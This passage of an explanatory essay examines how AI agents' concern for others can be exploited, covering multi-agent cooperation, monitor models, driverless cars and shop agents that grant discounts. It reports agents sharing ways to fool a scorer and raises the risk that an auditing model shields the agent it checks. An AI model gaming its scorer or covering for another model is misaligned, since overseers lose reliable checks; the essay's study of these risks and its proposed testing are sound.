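Alternatively, Cassel and colleagues, whose tests measured apparent concern between models, suggest that the agents may have seen the whole group as themselves, in which case their sacrifices served a larger "self" and were not altruistic. Many of the agents ran on the same model, and some had exactly the same task. But they gave themselves separate names, called helping others "altruistic" in their reasoning, and began signing messages to prevent impersonation, which suggests that they told one another apart. A simpler explanation for much of the cooperation is that they were all looking for a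 way to fool the scorer, so most discoveries could help the agent that shared them as well as the rest.

The principal loses in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Lowering an agent's λ towards others won't help if the agent regards them as itself. Removing a shared interest in cheating could help even if the agent's concern for others stays the same.

The risk matters most where companies use one model to check another. Cassel and colleagues point out that some writers on AI welfare count surveillance, modification and shutdown, all standard tools of oversight, as possible harms to AI systems. A monitor that cares about the agent it watches might therefore have a reason to shield it. They add that no one has yet established such a link in current models. If the link exists, a company couldn't rely on an auditing agent that feels sorry for the purchasing agent whose overspending it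 is meant to check.

### Cars that always stop

Driverless cars create a similar incentive even if they are not designed to value others' welfare. A car may stop for a pedestrian only because its operator wants to avoid injuries and lawsuits, and may give no weight to the pedestrian's time. But anyone who is sure the car will stop can take advantage of it, just as a player in Chicken does best by defecting against someone certain to cooperate.

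Suppose a pedestrian can save 20 seconds by stepping in front of the car instead of waiting for a gap, but this delays two passengers by 15 seconds each, or 30 seconds in total. An altruist with λ = 1 would not offer that trade. But once the pedestrian is in the road, braking is the only acceptable choice, whatever weight the car gives to anyone's time. The pedestrian has acted first and left the car to respond, just as the recipient who spends all his savings leaves the altruist to respond.

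An operator has few ways to respond to people who take advantage of a self-driving car's caution, since it can't threaten to hit them. It could make the car less hesitant when nobody is in danger, for example when taking its turn at a junction, but the car must be able to tell a person who is testing it from one who hasn't seen it. The operator could also record people who repeatedly block its cars and leave the matter to the police.

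The example shows only that the incentive exists. Pedestrians may not be sure that the car has seen them, and many will not risk their lives to save 20 seconds.

### How often, and why

A case report can often demonstrate a weakness with a single example, as Shapira and colleagues point out about their own method, but it can't show how common the weakness is. Their researchers were trying to break the agents, and the shop's customers at Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* were doing much the same for fun. Ordinary customers would probably try less hard, although a supplier with thousands of dollars at stake might try harder and wouldn't disclose how it had succeeded.

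Losses are also easy to miss. In Project Deal, 28 people had the weaker model in one of the mixed markets and the stronger one in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 11 preferred the weaker model's. Participants also gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. If people can't tell that their agent has done badly, they won't report it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting the agent.

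Estimating how often an agent approves requests by mistake requires a count of all the requests it received, including those it refused. Anthropic's figure for Cash, about eight approvals for each refusal, comes closest, but it covers only requests that Claudius chose to pass on and doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

To find the cause, a company could send its agent differently worded test requests for the same discount. One might describe a customer in hardship, another simply demand the discount, and a third cite a policy that doesn't exist. If the hardship request works best, the agent is probably responding to need. If the bare demand works just as well, the agent is more likely just obeying, and if only the false policy works, it needs a way to check claims. The company could compare these results with what the agent grants to real customers, most of whom aren't trying to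 make it fail.
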